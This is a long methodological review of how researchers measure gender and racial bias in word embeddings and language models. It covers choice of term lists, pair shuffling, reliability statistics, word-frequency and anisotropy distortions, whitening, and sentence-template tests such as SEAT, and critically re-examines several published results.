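Antoniak and Mimno measured how similar the vectors in each of six published lists of female terms were to an average vector for unpleasantness, using one embedding trained on reviews of romance novels and another trained on reviews of history books and biographies. The results were consistent across lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography. They varied similarly in the large Google News embedding. A researcher who compared the two genres using only one list could therefore find a difference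 in attitudes to women that would not appear with another list.

The six lists are all labeled "female" but contain quite different words. One has everyday words such as "woman", "she" and "her", another has "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third has stereotypically female occupations, including "nanny", "librarians" and "nurse". Using this third list to test whether "nurse" leans female would be circular.

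Antoniak and Mimno check whether a direction separates its own terms by ranking the whole vocabulary along it and measuring the gap between the two groups' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call this coherence. One pairing of male and female family terms scored 0.909. A pairing of surnames labelled "Black" and "White" scored 0.050, as expected, since "Harris" and "Robinson" are in both lists. The check catches failures like this one, but it can't confirm that a direction represents the attribute it is labelled with. Two randomly generated sets scored 1.000, one containing units of distance ("mile", "yards") and the other containing words like "example" and "instance".

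### What happens when the pairs are shuffled

A list of pairs also sets which words are opposite each other. In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the study without access to the original code and confirmed that lists with the same label give inconsistent scores. They also shuffled the ten standard gender pairs to test what happens when the right words are in the wrong pairs. In one version, "herself" was opposite "man" and "woman" was opposite "his".

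In an embedding trained on *New York Times* articles, the first principal component of the correctly ordered pairs had male words at one end and female words at the other. With shuffled pairs, the words at the ends were still related to gender, but "mother" and "boyfriend" were at the same end, as were "she" and "his". A concept's projection onto the component from the shuffled pairs would look like a gender score, but it would not measure whether the concept is closer to male or female words.

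A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first number in each vector represents gender and the second represents whether the word is a pronoun:

- woman = (1, 0) and man = (−1, 0)
- she = (1, 3) and he = (−1, 3)

When "woman" is paired with "man" and "she" with "he", both differences are (2, 0), where the first entry measures gender and the second measures whether the word is a pronoun. If "woman" is instead paired with "he" and "she" with "man", the differences are (2, −3) and (2, 3). The squared entries then add up to 8 for gender and 18 for pronouns, so the first principal component separates pronouns from nouns and gives "she" and "he" the same score. The average difference is still (2, 0), so averaging is safer when the pairing is doubtful.

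Antoniak and Mimno reported that the first component explains less of the variance when the two term sets are similar in meaning. Van der Togt and colleagues reproduced this result in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* text, but the relationship almost disappeared or slightly reversed in the two collections of book reviews. Some shuffled sets had a stronger first component than the ordered ones, so a dominant first component does not prove that the pairs are correct.

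### Three kinds of reliability

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested the reliability of bias measures as a psychologist would test a questionnaire. For each combination of two training methods (word2vec and GloVe) and three bodies of text, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in their random seed. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and the three formulas that Zhang and colleagues had compared.

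| Kind of reliability | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The random start of training | Above 0.6 for most words and pairs |
| Internal consistency | The gender pairs, or the words for a concept such as "maths" | At least 0.7 in most cases |
| Inter-rater | The scoring formula | Mostly low |

All three scales have a maximum of 1. The random start of training mattered little, at least for common words. In one set of embeddings, only 0.01% of the 10,000 most frequent English words had a test-retest reliability below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary.

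The other two results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that the choice of pair mattered a great deal and that two of the formulas largely agreed. Most of the conflict comes from the statistics. Du and colleagues measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which describes how reliable the average over a set of items is. If *k* pairs have an average correlation of *r* with one another and their scores vary equally, then:

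$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs is enough for alpha to reach the conventional threshold of 0.7. Alpha also ignores any constant shift in scores from one pair to another, even though such a shift can change a score's sign. So 23 pairs can give a dependable average even if any two pairs often disagree about "surgeon". This fits Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that, for social class, single pairs did badly and ten or more did much better.

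The low agreement between formulas may be partly due to their different scales. Du and colleagues report high correlations between the formulas' scores, from 0.84 to 0.92, but they measured inter-rater consistency with an intraclass correlation, which falls when scores have different spreads. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.053 for the lean and 0.431 for NBM. Two scores with those spreads would have an intraclass correlation of just 0.24 even if one were an exact multiple of the other. Unless the scores were put on a common scale before the comparison, the low figures are weak evidence that the formulas rank words differently.

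Concept words need the same scrutiny as gender terms, because a list that measures something fairly definite in one embedding may not do so in another. Eight words for mathematics gave consistent scores in an embedding trained on a science forum but inconsistent scores in one trained on a history forum. People who discuss history presumably use words like "equation" and "addition" in more varied ways.

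### How much a short list can show

The usual significance test for WEAT covers only part of this uncertainty. It shuffles the concepts but not the sensitive terms, so a low p-value doesn't show whether other terms would have given a similar result.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that published lists typically have only 5 to 50 words, and that WEAT averages the similarities for each concept before doing any statistics, which hides how much they vary. They simulated unbiased embeddings with two sets of eight concepts and two sets of eight terms, drawing every similarity at random from the same distribution. They picked out one sample with an effect size of 1.27, which looks large, and report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated samples were at least as extreme.

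That percentage can't be right for the simulation as described. If all the similarities are independent, so are the 16 leans, and an effect size beyond 1.27 in either direction should occur in about 1% of samples. A permutation test is also valid here and gives a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in twenty. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that WEAT finds bias where there is none. The concern about ignored variation is still reasonable, because real similarities are not independent and one unusual term can shift the leans of all 16 concepts in related ways.

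Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's analysis of real embeddings is more useful, mainly because it includes control words. An earlier study treated an average similarity of about 0.14 between religious words and stereotypes as a sign of bias. They compared the same religious words with neutral ones such as "ballpark" and "hamburger" in an embedding trained on Reddit, and about 44% of those similarities were further from zero than 0.14.

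They then fitted a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. For each word naming a group, such as "muslim" or "priest", the model estimates its average distance from four kinds of words:

- stereotypes of that group
- stereotypes of other groups
- human attributes that are not stereotypes
- neutral words

If an embedding contains stereotypes about a group, words for that group should be closer to its own stereotypes than to those of other groups. For religion, with 15 group words and 11 attributes, none of the three embeddings tested showed this pattern systematically. The same was true of race. In the Reddit embedding, gender words were much closer to stereotypes (a distance of about 0.6) than to neutral words (about 0.9), but they were about equally close to male and female stereotypes. This looks like a general link between words about people,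 with little sign of gender bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that word lists this short seldom give strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

The model probably overstates the uncertainty because it has no term for how close an attribute is to people words in general. Closeness to every group cancels out in a lean, but in the model it adds to the uncertainty. The researchers also judged differences largely by whether the ranges overlapped, which they admit is crude, since two ranges can overlap even when the difference between them is real. The 11 attributes therefore gave no strong evidence of bias, but this doesn't show that there is none.

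### Race and other attributes without clean pairs

Sensitive terms are easier to choose for gender than for race, because English has many matching gendered words, such as "aunt" and "uncle". Race has few such pairs, and its categories are disputed. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, by Field, Blodgett and colleagues, reviewed 79 papers on language technology and found that most treated race as a fixed, one-dimensional variable with a correct label for each person. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared public embeddings with surveys of people's beliefs on seventeen dimensions of meaning and found a much better match for gender than for race. Some of that gap may arise because "black" and "white" are also colour words.

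Names avoid the colour problem. *Anchoring race* (2026) tested several ways of building a race direction in three embeddings: Google News, a South African news embedding and one based largely on Wikipedia. Directions between sub-Saharan African and European names were the most stable, transferred best between embeddings and had the highest correlation with human ratings. American names transferred less well, which is a reason to be cautious about using WEAT's African American and European American names on text from other countries.

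A name like "Thabo" suggests southern Africa, a language and a man as well as a race, so a direction built from such names will partly measure geography and language. "Africa–Europe direction" is a more accurate label for the result, and a low score on it for an American concept may be weak evidence about race in the United States.

Terms for two groups can also differ in how they relate to words in general. Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2026), in *Whose Centre Holds?*, published in *Social Science Computer Review* in June, projected 180 everyday words that should have nothing to do with race onto Africa–Europe name directions. If the two ends were equivalent, the words should spread evenly around zero. They leaned towards the European names instead:

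| Embedding | Average projection (negative is towards European names) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-News | −0.31 | −0.33 to −0.29 |
| South African news | −0.04 | −0.04 to −0.03 |
| Google News | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 |

The intervals come from recalculating the direction 1,000 times, each time with a random 80% of the names. The average was on the European side every time, so this result does not depend on a few unusual names. In Wiki-News, at least 99% of the neutral words were on that side. Ohamadike and colleagues interpret this as whiteness being an unmarked norm, the default that a writer doesn't need to mention.

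This interpretation is plausible for Wiki-News but doubtful for the South African and Google News embeddings. Replacing the common words with rare ones nearly eliminated the skew in the South African embedding and, for most sets, moved it slightly towards the African names in Google News, which suggests that word frequency is part of the cause. Also, zero is the midpoint between the groups only if the average vectors for the two sets of names have the same length.

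Whatever its cause, the skew changes how to interpret a score. In Wiki-News, a concept with a projection of −0.20 is 0.11 closer to the African names than the average neutral word is, but a researcher who didn't compare it with neutral words would report a lean toward the European names, because the score is on the European side of zero.

### The overshoot test

Ohamadike and colleagues also tested whether one end of the direction influences the score more than the other. They projected each neutral word onto the African–European direction to get its score, and separately onto the average African name and the average European name. They then used each of the two name projections to predict the score. If one predicts it much better than the other, or with a much steeper slope, the direction "overshoots" that side.

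In Google News, the African side dominated. With Nigerian and European names, the shares of variance that the two sides explained differed by 0.62. In the South African embedding, the European side dominated. In Wiki-News, the African side dominated in only 59% of 1,000 resamples, so a different sample could easily have reversed that result.

In 87% of comparisons, the dominant side was the one whose one-sided projections varied more from word to word. Simple algebra explains why. Write *a* and *e* for a word's inner products with the average African name and the average European name. The two-sided score is their difference divided by a constant:

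$$\text{score} = \frac{a - e}{\|\bar{a} - \bar{e}\|}$$

When one of two numbers varies more, it accounts for more of the variation in their difference. If *a* has twice the standard deviation of *e* and the two are uncorrelated, *a* accounts for 80% of the variance in the score and *e* for 20%. Correlation between them changes the percentages but not which one accounts for more. Scaling the average vectors to length 1 first would allow exceptions, which may account for the other 13%. Overshoot is therefore another way of describing unequal spread rather than a separate kind of bias.

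The unequal spread still matters because it makes a concept's race score in Google News depend mostly on how the concept relates to African names and only slightly on how it relates to European ones. Two concepts can have the same score for different reasons, and publishing *a* and *e* alongside the difference would show this.

### Disagreement about which words are neutral

All of these corrections rely on words that are assumed to be neutral, but it is hard to establish that they are. Ohamadike and colleagues asked a chatbot for common English words, removed those with an obvious racial association, and had five people rate the rest from 1 (clearly neutral) to 4 (clearly associated with race). The raters agreed no better than chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.01. By comparison,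 26 people who had rated the names as African or European reached 0.62.

The alpha value may exaggerate the disagreement between raters. Alpha measures whether raters distinguish between items in the same way, and it can be close to zero when nearly everyone gives nearly every word a 1, because there are few differences to agree on. This may partly explain the value here, since the researchers had already removed the suspicious words. They dealt with the disagreement by keeping only words with an average rating of 2 or below.

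The ratings give little support for treating any word as more neutral than another. An average of −0.04 might depend on such fine distinctions, but the large skew in Wiki-News doesn't, because almost all of the 180 words were on the same side.

### A procedure for choosing and testing terms

The result will depend on the choice of terms even when the terms are better, but a researcher can measure that dependence and make it hard to exploit. Most of the steps take little extra work because they reuse existing vectors and change only the arithmetic.

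1. **Fix the lists before calculating any scores.** Choose several published or independently written lists for each group, along with the concepts and a set of control words, and record the reason for each choice. Ready-made lists are a starting point and no more, which is how Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms* describes the ones supplied with its software. Remove any term that also appears among the concepts or in the opposite group's list.

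2. **Check that the pairs agree.** Calculate the cosines between their difference vectors. If the average is near 0.5, expect single pairs to disagree often about the direction of a lean. A pair that is nearly at right angles to the others probably measures something else.

3. **Report the spread.** Give each concept's lean for every list and for every single pair or term, not just the overall average. Suppose "surgeon" has leans towards the male terms of 0.06, 0.04 and −0.03 with three lists. The average is 0.02, but the honest result is that the direction depends on the list. If "nurse" leans female with every list and nearly every pair, the claim is much safer.

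4. **Subtract the control words' average lean.** This shows whether a concept leans further than ordinary words do. Repeat the calculation with a different set of control words, since people may not agree that the first set is neutral.

5. **Test the direction on terms that did not help to build it.** With ten pairs, build the direction from nine and check whether the female term in the tenth is further towards the female end than its partner. Repeat this with each pair left out in turn. A useless direction would get about five of the ten right. Names have no partners, so hold back a fifth of each group's names instead and calculate the AUC on those.

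## Word frequency, vector length and shared components

Even well-chosen terms can give a misleading lean, because cosine similarity also depends on how often words occur in the training text and on components shared by all of a model's vectors. A score can therefore change even if the association it is meant to measure stays the same.

### Equal associations, unequal cosines

In word2vec and GloVe, frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this can make a neutral word appear to lean. Their proof assumes an embedding that reproduces the statistics of its text exactly. In a word2vec embedding of this kind, if a concept *w* is equally likely to appear near the terms *x* and *y*, its inner products with them are equal. But cosine similarity divides by length, which leaves a lean of:

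$$\cos(w, x) - \cos(w, y) = \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|} \left( \frac{1}{\|x\|} - \frac{1}{\|y\|} \right)$$

This is zero only if *x* and *y* have the same length or the inner product is zero. Squared length increases linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so two terms with the same length must also be equally frequent.

Suppose the squared length of a word's vector is 4.5 times the base-10 logarithm of the word's count, minus 2. A term that occurs a million times then has length 5, and one that occurs ten thousand times has length 4. A concept of length 2 whose inner product with both terms is 4 has cosines of 0.40 and 0.50, so it leans 0.10 towards the rarer term. If the inner products were −4, the cosines would be −0.40 and −0.50, and the concept would lean 0.10 towards the more common term.

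The distortion therefore differs between concepts in size and direction, so WEAT may not cancel it by subtracting one set of concepts from another. RIPA avoids this problem in this idealised setting because *w* · (*x* − *y*) is zero whatever the vectors' lengths.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the issue often goes unnoticed in gender tests because pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies. Some pairs do. In the English Wikipedia text used in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023), "boy" occurs 124,326 times and "girl" 141,616 times. But "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million. With the invented constants above, that gap would give the example concept a lean of about 0.015. Real leans are also small, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across common words in Zhang and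 colleagues' data.

### Shuffling the text and thinning out "he"

Valentini and colleagues tested whether word frequency alone can make embeddings lean male or female. They randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia five times and trained new embeddings on the results. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word had a real association with either gender. Frequent words still leaned male in both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. The effect sizes were large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. However, these effect sizes are average leans divided by their spread. Shuffling removes most of what makes words differ, which would reduce the spread, so the effect sizes could be large even if the leans themselves were small.

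A score based directly on co-occurrence counts showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. It uses the same log ratio that RIPA is meant to recover. But it counts only direct neighbours, so it misses indirect associations through synonyms, and it is noisy for rare words.

In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of one term and left the rest of the text largely alone. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above 3.3 million. Because the deletions were random, the typical context of "he" did not change. They then measured how far about 4,400 words leaned toward "she" or "he".

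The three embedding methods responded differently:

- In word2vec, frequent concepts moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, while other concepts hardly moved.
- In fastText, concepts of every frequency moved towards "she", and eventually all of them leaned female.
- In GloVe, frequent concepts moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare concepts towards the rarer one.

The effect in GloVe was large enough to reverse rankings. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Valentini and colleagues found similar shifts for ethnicity, measured with "african" and "european", and for affluence, measured with "rich" and "poor".

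The most extreme version of the experiment cut the frequency of "he" by a factor of more than 1,000. In the original text, "he" is only 3.4 times as frequent as "she", and the words in the other two pairs differ in frequency by less than a factor of two. A word that occurs 10,000 times also gets a noisier vector than one that occurs millions of times. The experiment shows that the scores are sensitive to frequency, but it probably exaggerates the error in a typical gender test. Tests that use names are more susceptible to this error, because the frequencies of names can differ greatly.

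Scaling every vector to length 1 doesn't remove the effect of word frequency. When Valentini and colleagues did this and ran PCA, the two main components still tracked frequency. They also trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of method and settings, and the similarity between words depended on their frequency in every combination.

### Rare names and anti-Black scores

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where word frequency could have produced a false social finding. The researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets posted between 2010 and 2014 from 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so they trained one word2vec model on a mixture of tweets from every area, then continued training a separate copy for each area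 on 500,000 of its tweets. They ran WEAT on each copy, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

The anti-Black WEAT scores correlated with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with an asterisk where p < 0.05. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

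| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

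All five relationships remained significant with the standard controls, but none did once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones.

The proposed mechanism is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where fewer Black Americans live, so those areas get higher anti-Black scores.

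Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations. This is too strong for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls and only its significance changes. Name frequency also tracks the Black share of the population closely, so controlling for it could remove some real differences in attitudes. But in the first row, areas with more racial resentment already had *lower* anti-Black scores, which is hard to explain if WEAT was measuring hostility.

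### When every vector points the same way

In many language models, word vectors point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. This property is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh found an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, well before the last layer.

A shared component does limited harm if every vector contains the same amount of it. Let *s* be its share of each vector's squared length, and cos′ the cosine between what remains of two vectors once it is removed. Then:

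$$\cos = s + (1 - s)\cos{}'$$

Subtracting one cosine from another cancels *s*, but the lean is still multiplied by 1 − *s*. With *s* = 0.997, a lean of 0.3 in the remaining part becomes 0.0009. WEAT's effect size would not change, because it is divided by the spread of the leans, which shrinks by the same factor.

The result is much less reliable if the shares differ even slightly. Suppose the shared component makes up 0.998 of one term's squared length, 0.996 of the other's and 0.997 of the concept's. It then contributes about 0.9975 to the first term's cosine with the concept and about 0.9965 to the second's. This difference of 0.0010 is unrelated to the concept's meaning, but it is larger than the real lean of 0.0009.

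The shared component is often concentrated in a few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens. One dimension out of 768 contributed 76% in GPT-2's last layer, 88% in BERT's second-to-last layer and more than 99% in XLNet's second-to-last layer. In word2vec and GloVe, no single dimension contributed more than about 11%. In XLNet's last layer, the largest of these "rogue dimensions" had an average value of 180, while the other dimensions averaged close to zero.

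A dimension that is large but constant raises all cosines without affecting which pairs are most similar, while one that varies a lot from token to token can decide the ranking. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in BERT's second-to-last layer, compared with 99.8% in word2vec. A lean in that layer of BERT could therefore depend mostly on one dimension. The dominant dimensions correlated with a token's position and with punctuation, and setting them to zero generally changed the model's predictions much less than their weight in the cosine would suggest.

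### Current embedding models

Those models date from 2018 and 2019, but newer ones have shared components too. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the vectors of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 38 embedding models. The average vectors ranged in length from 0.19 to 0.86. For unit vectors, the square of this length is the average cosine between random pairs, so two unrelated sentences have a typical cosine of about 0.04 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.72 in multilingual-e5-large-instruct. The researchers deliberately added models with long average vectors, so the sample overstates how common such models are.

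In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the average vectors for English text and for a mixture of ten languages were nearly the same (cosine 0.97). Adding an instruction to classify the text rotated the average vector by about 30 degrees, so researchers who correct for the average should estimate it with the same prompt they use in the test.

Dominant dimensions seem to be rarer in these models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. In the ten models whose most variable dimension held less than 1% of the total variance, no alternative improved on cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, comparing the rank order of the numbers in the two vectors beat cosine by 0.053 in correlation with the correct answers.

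Most models built for search or sentence similarity were in the first group, but E5-Mistral was in the second, despite being trained to work with cosine. The check takes little compute, so researchers can run it before any bias test. Parupudi did not test bias, so it is unknown whether rank-based comparison would give better leans.

### Looking at the cosines behind an effect size

*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) proposes reporting WEAT at three levels. The first is the usual effect size. The second gives a separate effect size for each set of concepts, and the third gives the average and standard deviation of the cosines between each set of concepts and each set of terms. The third level shows when cosine similarity is no longer informative.

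In the smallest GPT-2 model, all these averages were between 0.97 and 0.99, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less. Only one of ten standard tests was significant, and it had a negative sign. In GPT-2 XL, the averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.49 with more variation, and eight of the ten tests were significant in the expected direction. Wolfe and colleagues advise against relying on the smaller model's scores. They set no cutoff, so researchers have to judge the cases in between.

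The third level is also useful for static embeddings. In GloVe, the maths and arts test had an effect size of 1.05, but the arts words had average cosines of 0.23 with male terms and 0.24 with female terms, and the maths words had averages of 0.10 and 0.09. African American names had averages between −0.01 and 0.02 with both pleasant and unpleasant words, so the effect size for race was large even though these names had almost no association with either set. Wolfe and colleagues think the names were too rare in the training text, which fits van Loon and colleagues' account.

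Differences this small can reverse when the wording changes. In CLIP, a model that compares images with text, the effect size for the association of pictures of White and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words was 1.05. Putting "a picture that brings to mind" before each word changed it to −1.20, although none of the four average cosines changed by more than about 0.01.

### What the corrections fix and what they can destroy

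**Subtracting the mean.** The simplest correction subtracts the average vector, μ, of a large sample of text. If *ā* and *b̄* are the averages of the two sets of terms, scaled as in WEAT, a concept's lean becomes:

$$(w - \mu) \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b}) = w \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b}) - \mu \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b})$$

Subtracting the mean vector μ shifts every concept's lean by the same amount. In the toy example, if μ is (0.9, 0.1), which leans 0.12 towards "man", the lean of "nurse" towards "woman" rises from 0.336 to 0.456. This corrects the zero point but leaves the ranking and the WEAT effect size unchanged. Rescaling the centred vectors to length 1, as most researchers do, can change both. With or without rescaling, the correction defines average text as neutral, so, like double centring, it can remove a real skew.

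**Standardising the dimensions.** Timkey and van Schijndel subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which stops a few dimensions from dominating the cosine similarity. Cosines then matched human judgements of word similarity more closely. However, standardising gives every dimension equal weight, including those that hold mostly noise. If a dominant dimension carries information about gender, standardising reduces its influence too.

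**Whitening** equalises the variance in every direction, not just along each dimension. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The two models listed just before BERT in the table are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained to spread sentences apart.

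| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Tests out of 10 that changed significance |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 |

In GPT-2, whitening changed the effect size for musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words from −0.87 to 1.05. The new sign is far more believable, and the model's agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, agreement with the same ratings fell slightly, so there is little reason to prefer its whitened results.

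Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were tests of race. Ono and colleagues do not establish why. Word frequency is a plausible cause, because the names differ in frequency, the main components of static embeddings correlate with it, and whitening shrinks those components.

Whitening is a poor default for current embedding models. Ren and colleagues found that it lowered average benchmark scores by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points in all five models they tested, whereas removing only the direction of the mean helped slightly or made almost no difference. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise concludes that how spread out embeddings should be depends on the task. Ono and colleagues recommend publishing results both with and without whitening, which seems wise because the two often conflict.

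**Matching frequencies.** None of these methods guarantees that frequency has no effect. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing terms so that the two groups have similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training to make the frequencies more even. Matching can force a researcher to drop the most natural terms, including "he" and "she". With names, it may mean comparing common Black names with unusual White ones, which could also differ in age or class. Duplicating documents requires retraining and changes the frequency of every other word in them. For a commercial model, the researcher usually can't see the training text and has to estimate frequencies from another source.

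A comparison with random terms shows how large a lean can arise without the sensitive attribute, and it doesn't change the vectors. Ethayarajh's version subtracts the average cosine of random words. This makes a single cosine interpretable, but it has no effect on a lean, which is a difference between cosines, because the average cancels out. To test a lean, the researcher can replace each sensitive term with a random word of similar frequency, recalculate the lean, and repeat this a thousand times. If "nurse" leans 0.08 towards the female terms and 30% of the random sets give a lean at least as large in either direction, the result is weak.

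Shuffling the labels "male" and "female" among the original terms is easier but less informative. If the male terms are mostly the frequent ones, the real division differs from the shuffled ones in frequency as well as gender, and either could explain an unusual lean. Frequent and rare concepts can also shift in opposite directions, so the control concepts for "nurse" should be neutral words that are about as common.

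## Applying the tests to sentence embeddings and language models

A contextual model represents a concept with different vectors depending on the input. "Nurse" on its own, "nurse" inside "This is a nurse." and a whole sentence about a nurse give three different vectors, which can lean differently along the sensitive-attribute direction.

### Context, layer, token and prefix

*Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of ten language models, compares vectors taken from a word alone, from the word in a fixed sentence ("What is the meaning of the word nurse?"), and from an average over several sentences containing the word. Each method has a drawback for bias tests. A word on its own sits at or near the first position, where vectors can be abnormally long. Natural sentences about nurses often contain "she", so an average over them can pick up gender from the neighbouring words. A fixed sentence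 avoids both problems, but its wording may affect the score.

The choice of layer has received less attention. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* uses the final layer and states that the choice of layer and pooling still needs systematic study. Users of a finished embedding model don't have to choose a layer, because they receive only one pooled vector.

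Which token's vector to use depends on how the model processes text. GPT-style models work from left to right, so a token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. In "The nurse is here.", the vector for "nurse" cannot depend on "is here". The last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. Averaging all the tokens' vectors gives extra weight to early words, because they influence every later vector. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) cites this extra weight as a reason averaging performs poorly in left-to-right models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found averaging the most consistent option for single words, and chose the sentence "This is a {word}." as a neutral frame. The two results are compatible, because averaging over a word of two or three tokens gives the early ones little extra weight.

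Some embedding models are also trained on text with a prefix. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of models for recruitment, puts "passage:" before every biography. It puts "query:" before each context sentence and "passage:" before its possible completions. This matches how search systems use the E5 models it tests. Leaving the prefix out is no more neutral, since it gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on.

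### Templates that should make no difference

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies WEAT to sentences. It puts each word into "bleached" templates, such as "This is the …", which are supposed to add no meaning. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on BERT.

They drew 20 random samples of ten professions from a stereotypically female list and 20 from a stereotypically male one. They scored each sample with SEAT using every template, then correlated the scores between templates. Interchangeable templates would rank the samples in nearly the same order, but many correlations were weak and some were negative. "There is the …" and "The … is there." contain the same words, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation.

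The researchers also compared the words that BERT expects in the blank. If *P* and *Q* are its probabilities for two templates, their relative entropy is:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and rises as they diverge. These are some of the distances from "This is the …":

| Template | All words | Gendered words only |
|---|---|---|
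| That is the … | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The … is here. | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| The … is a person. | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The … is a (hidden word). | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The … is an engineer. | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The … is a nurse with superior technical skills. | 5.02 | 0.72 |

The last two templates are deliberately meaningful, and over the full vocabulary they are the furthest away. For gendered words, though, the template with a hidden word is further away than the one about a nurse, which counts against calling that template bleached. Templates that are close together can also disagree. "The … is a person." is close to "This is the …" on gendered words, but the researchers gave it as their example of a template with negative correlations.

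The choice of vector also affected the scores. BERT places a marker at the start of each text, and SEAT uses that marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Delobelle and colleagues compared six ways of getting a vector and found that scores from the opening marker correlated weakly with those from the other methods. Even two versions of the marker method, with and without a template, agreed poorly. Using the target word's vector gave more stable results across templates.

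The low correlations probably overstate the disagreement between templates. Random samples from the same list should differ only slightly in how stereotyped they are, so two templates could agree that nurses lean female and engineers lean male and still rank the samples differently. But published comparisons of models or debiasing methods often rely on differences that are just as small.

### Newer checks

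*Reference-Based Bias Detection* includes a more recent test of wording. It compares fine-tuned versions of a model with the original by measuring how much more similar a group is to praise than to criticism in each. Fine-tuning can reshape the whole embedding space, so the method first describes each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, which makes the coordinates comparable across versions.

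In Llama, the researchers tried six wordings of the sentences about groups and six of the sentences expressing praise and criticism. For each wording, they used AUC to measure how well the score picked out versions whose output had become more biased. The AUC averaged 0.902 (standard deviation 0.008) across the group wordings and 0.863 (standard deviation 0.030) across the praise and criticism wordings. The method also beat a SEAT-style score whether they pooled by average, maximum or last token.

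This result is encouraging, but the test is easier than the one BERT failed. The task was to distinguish heavily altered models from less altered ones, and a score can separate them with any wording while still giving inconsistent results for individual groups. The researchers say that the method does not identify which groups are affected.

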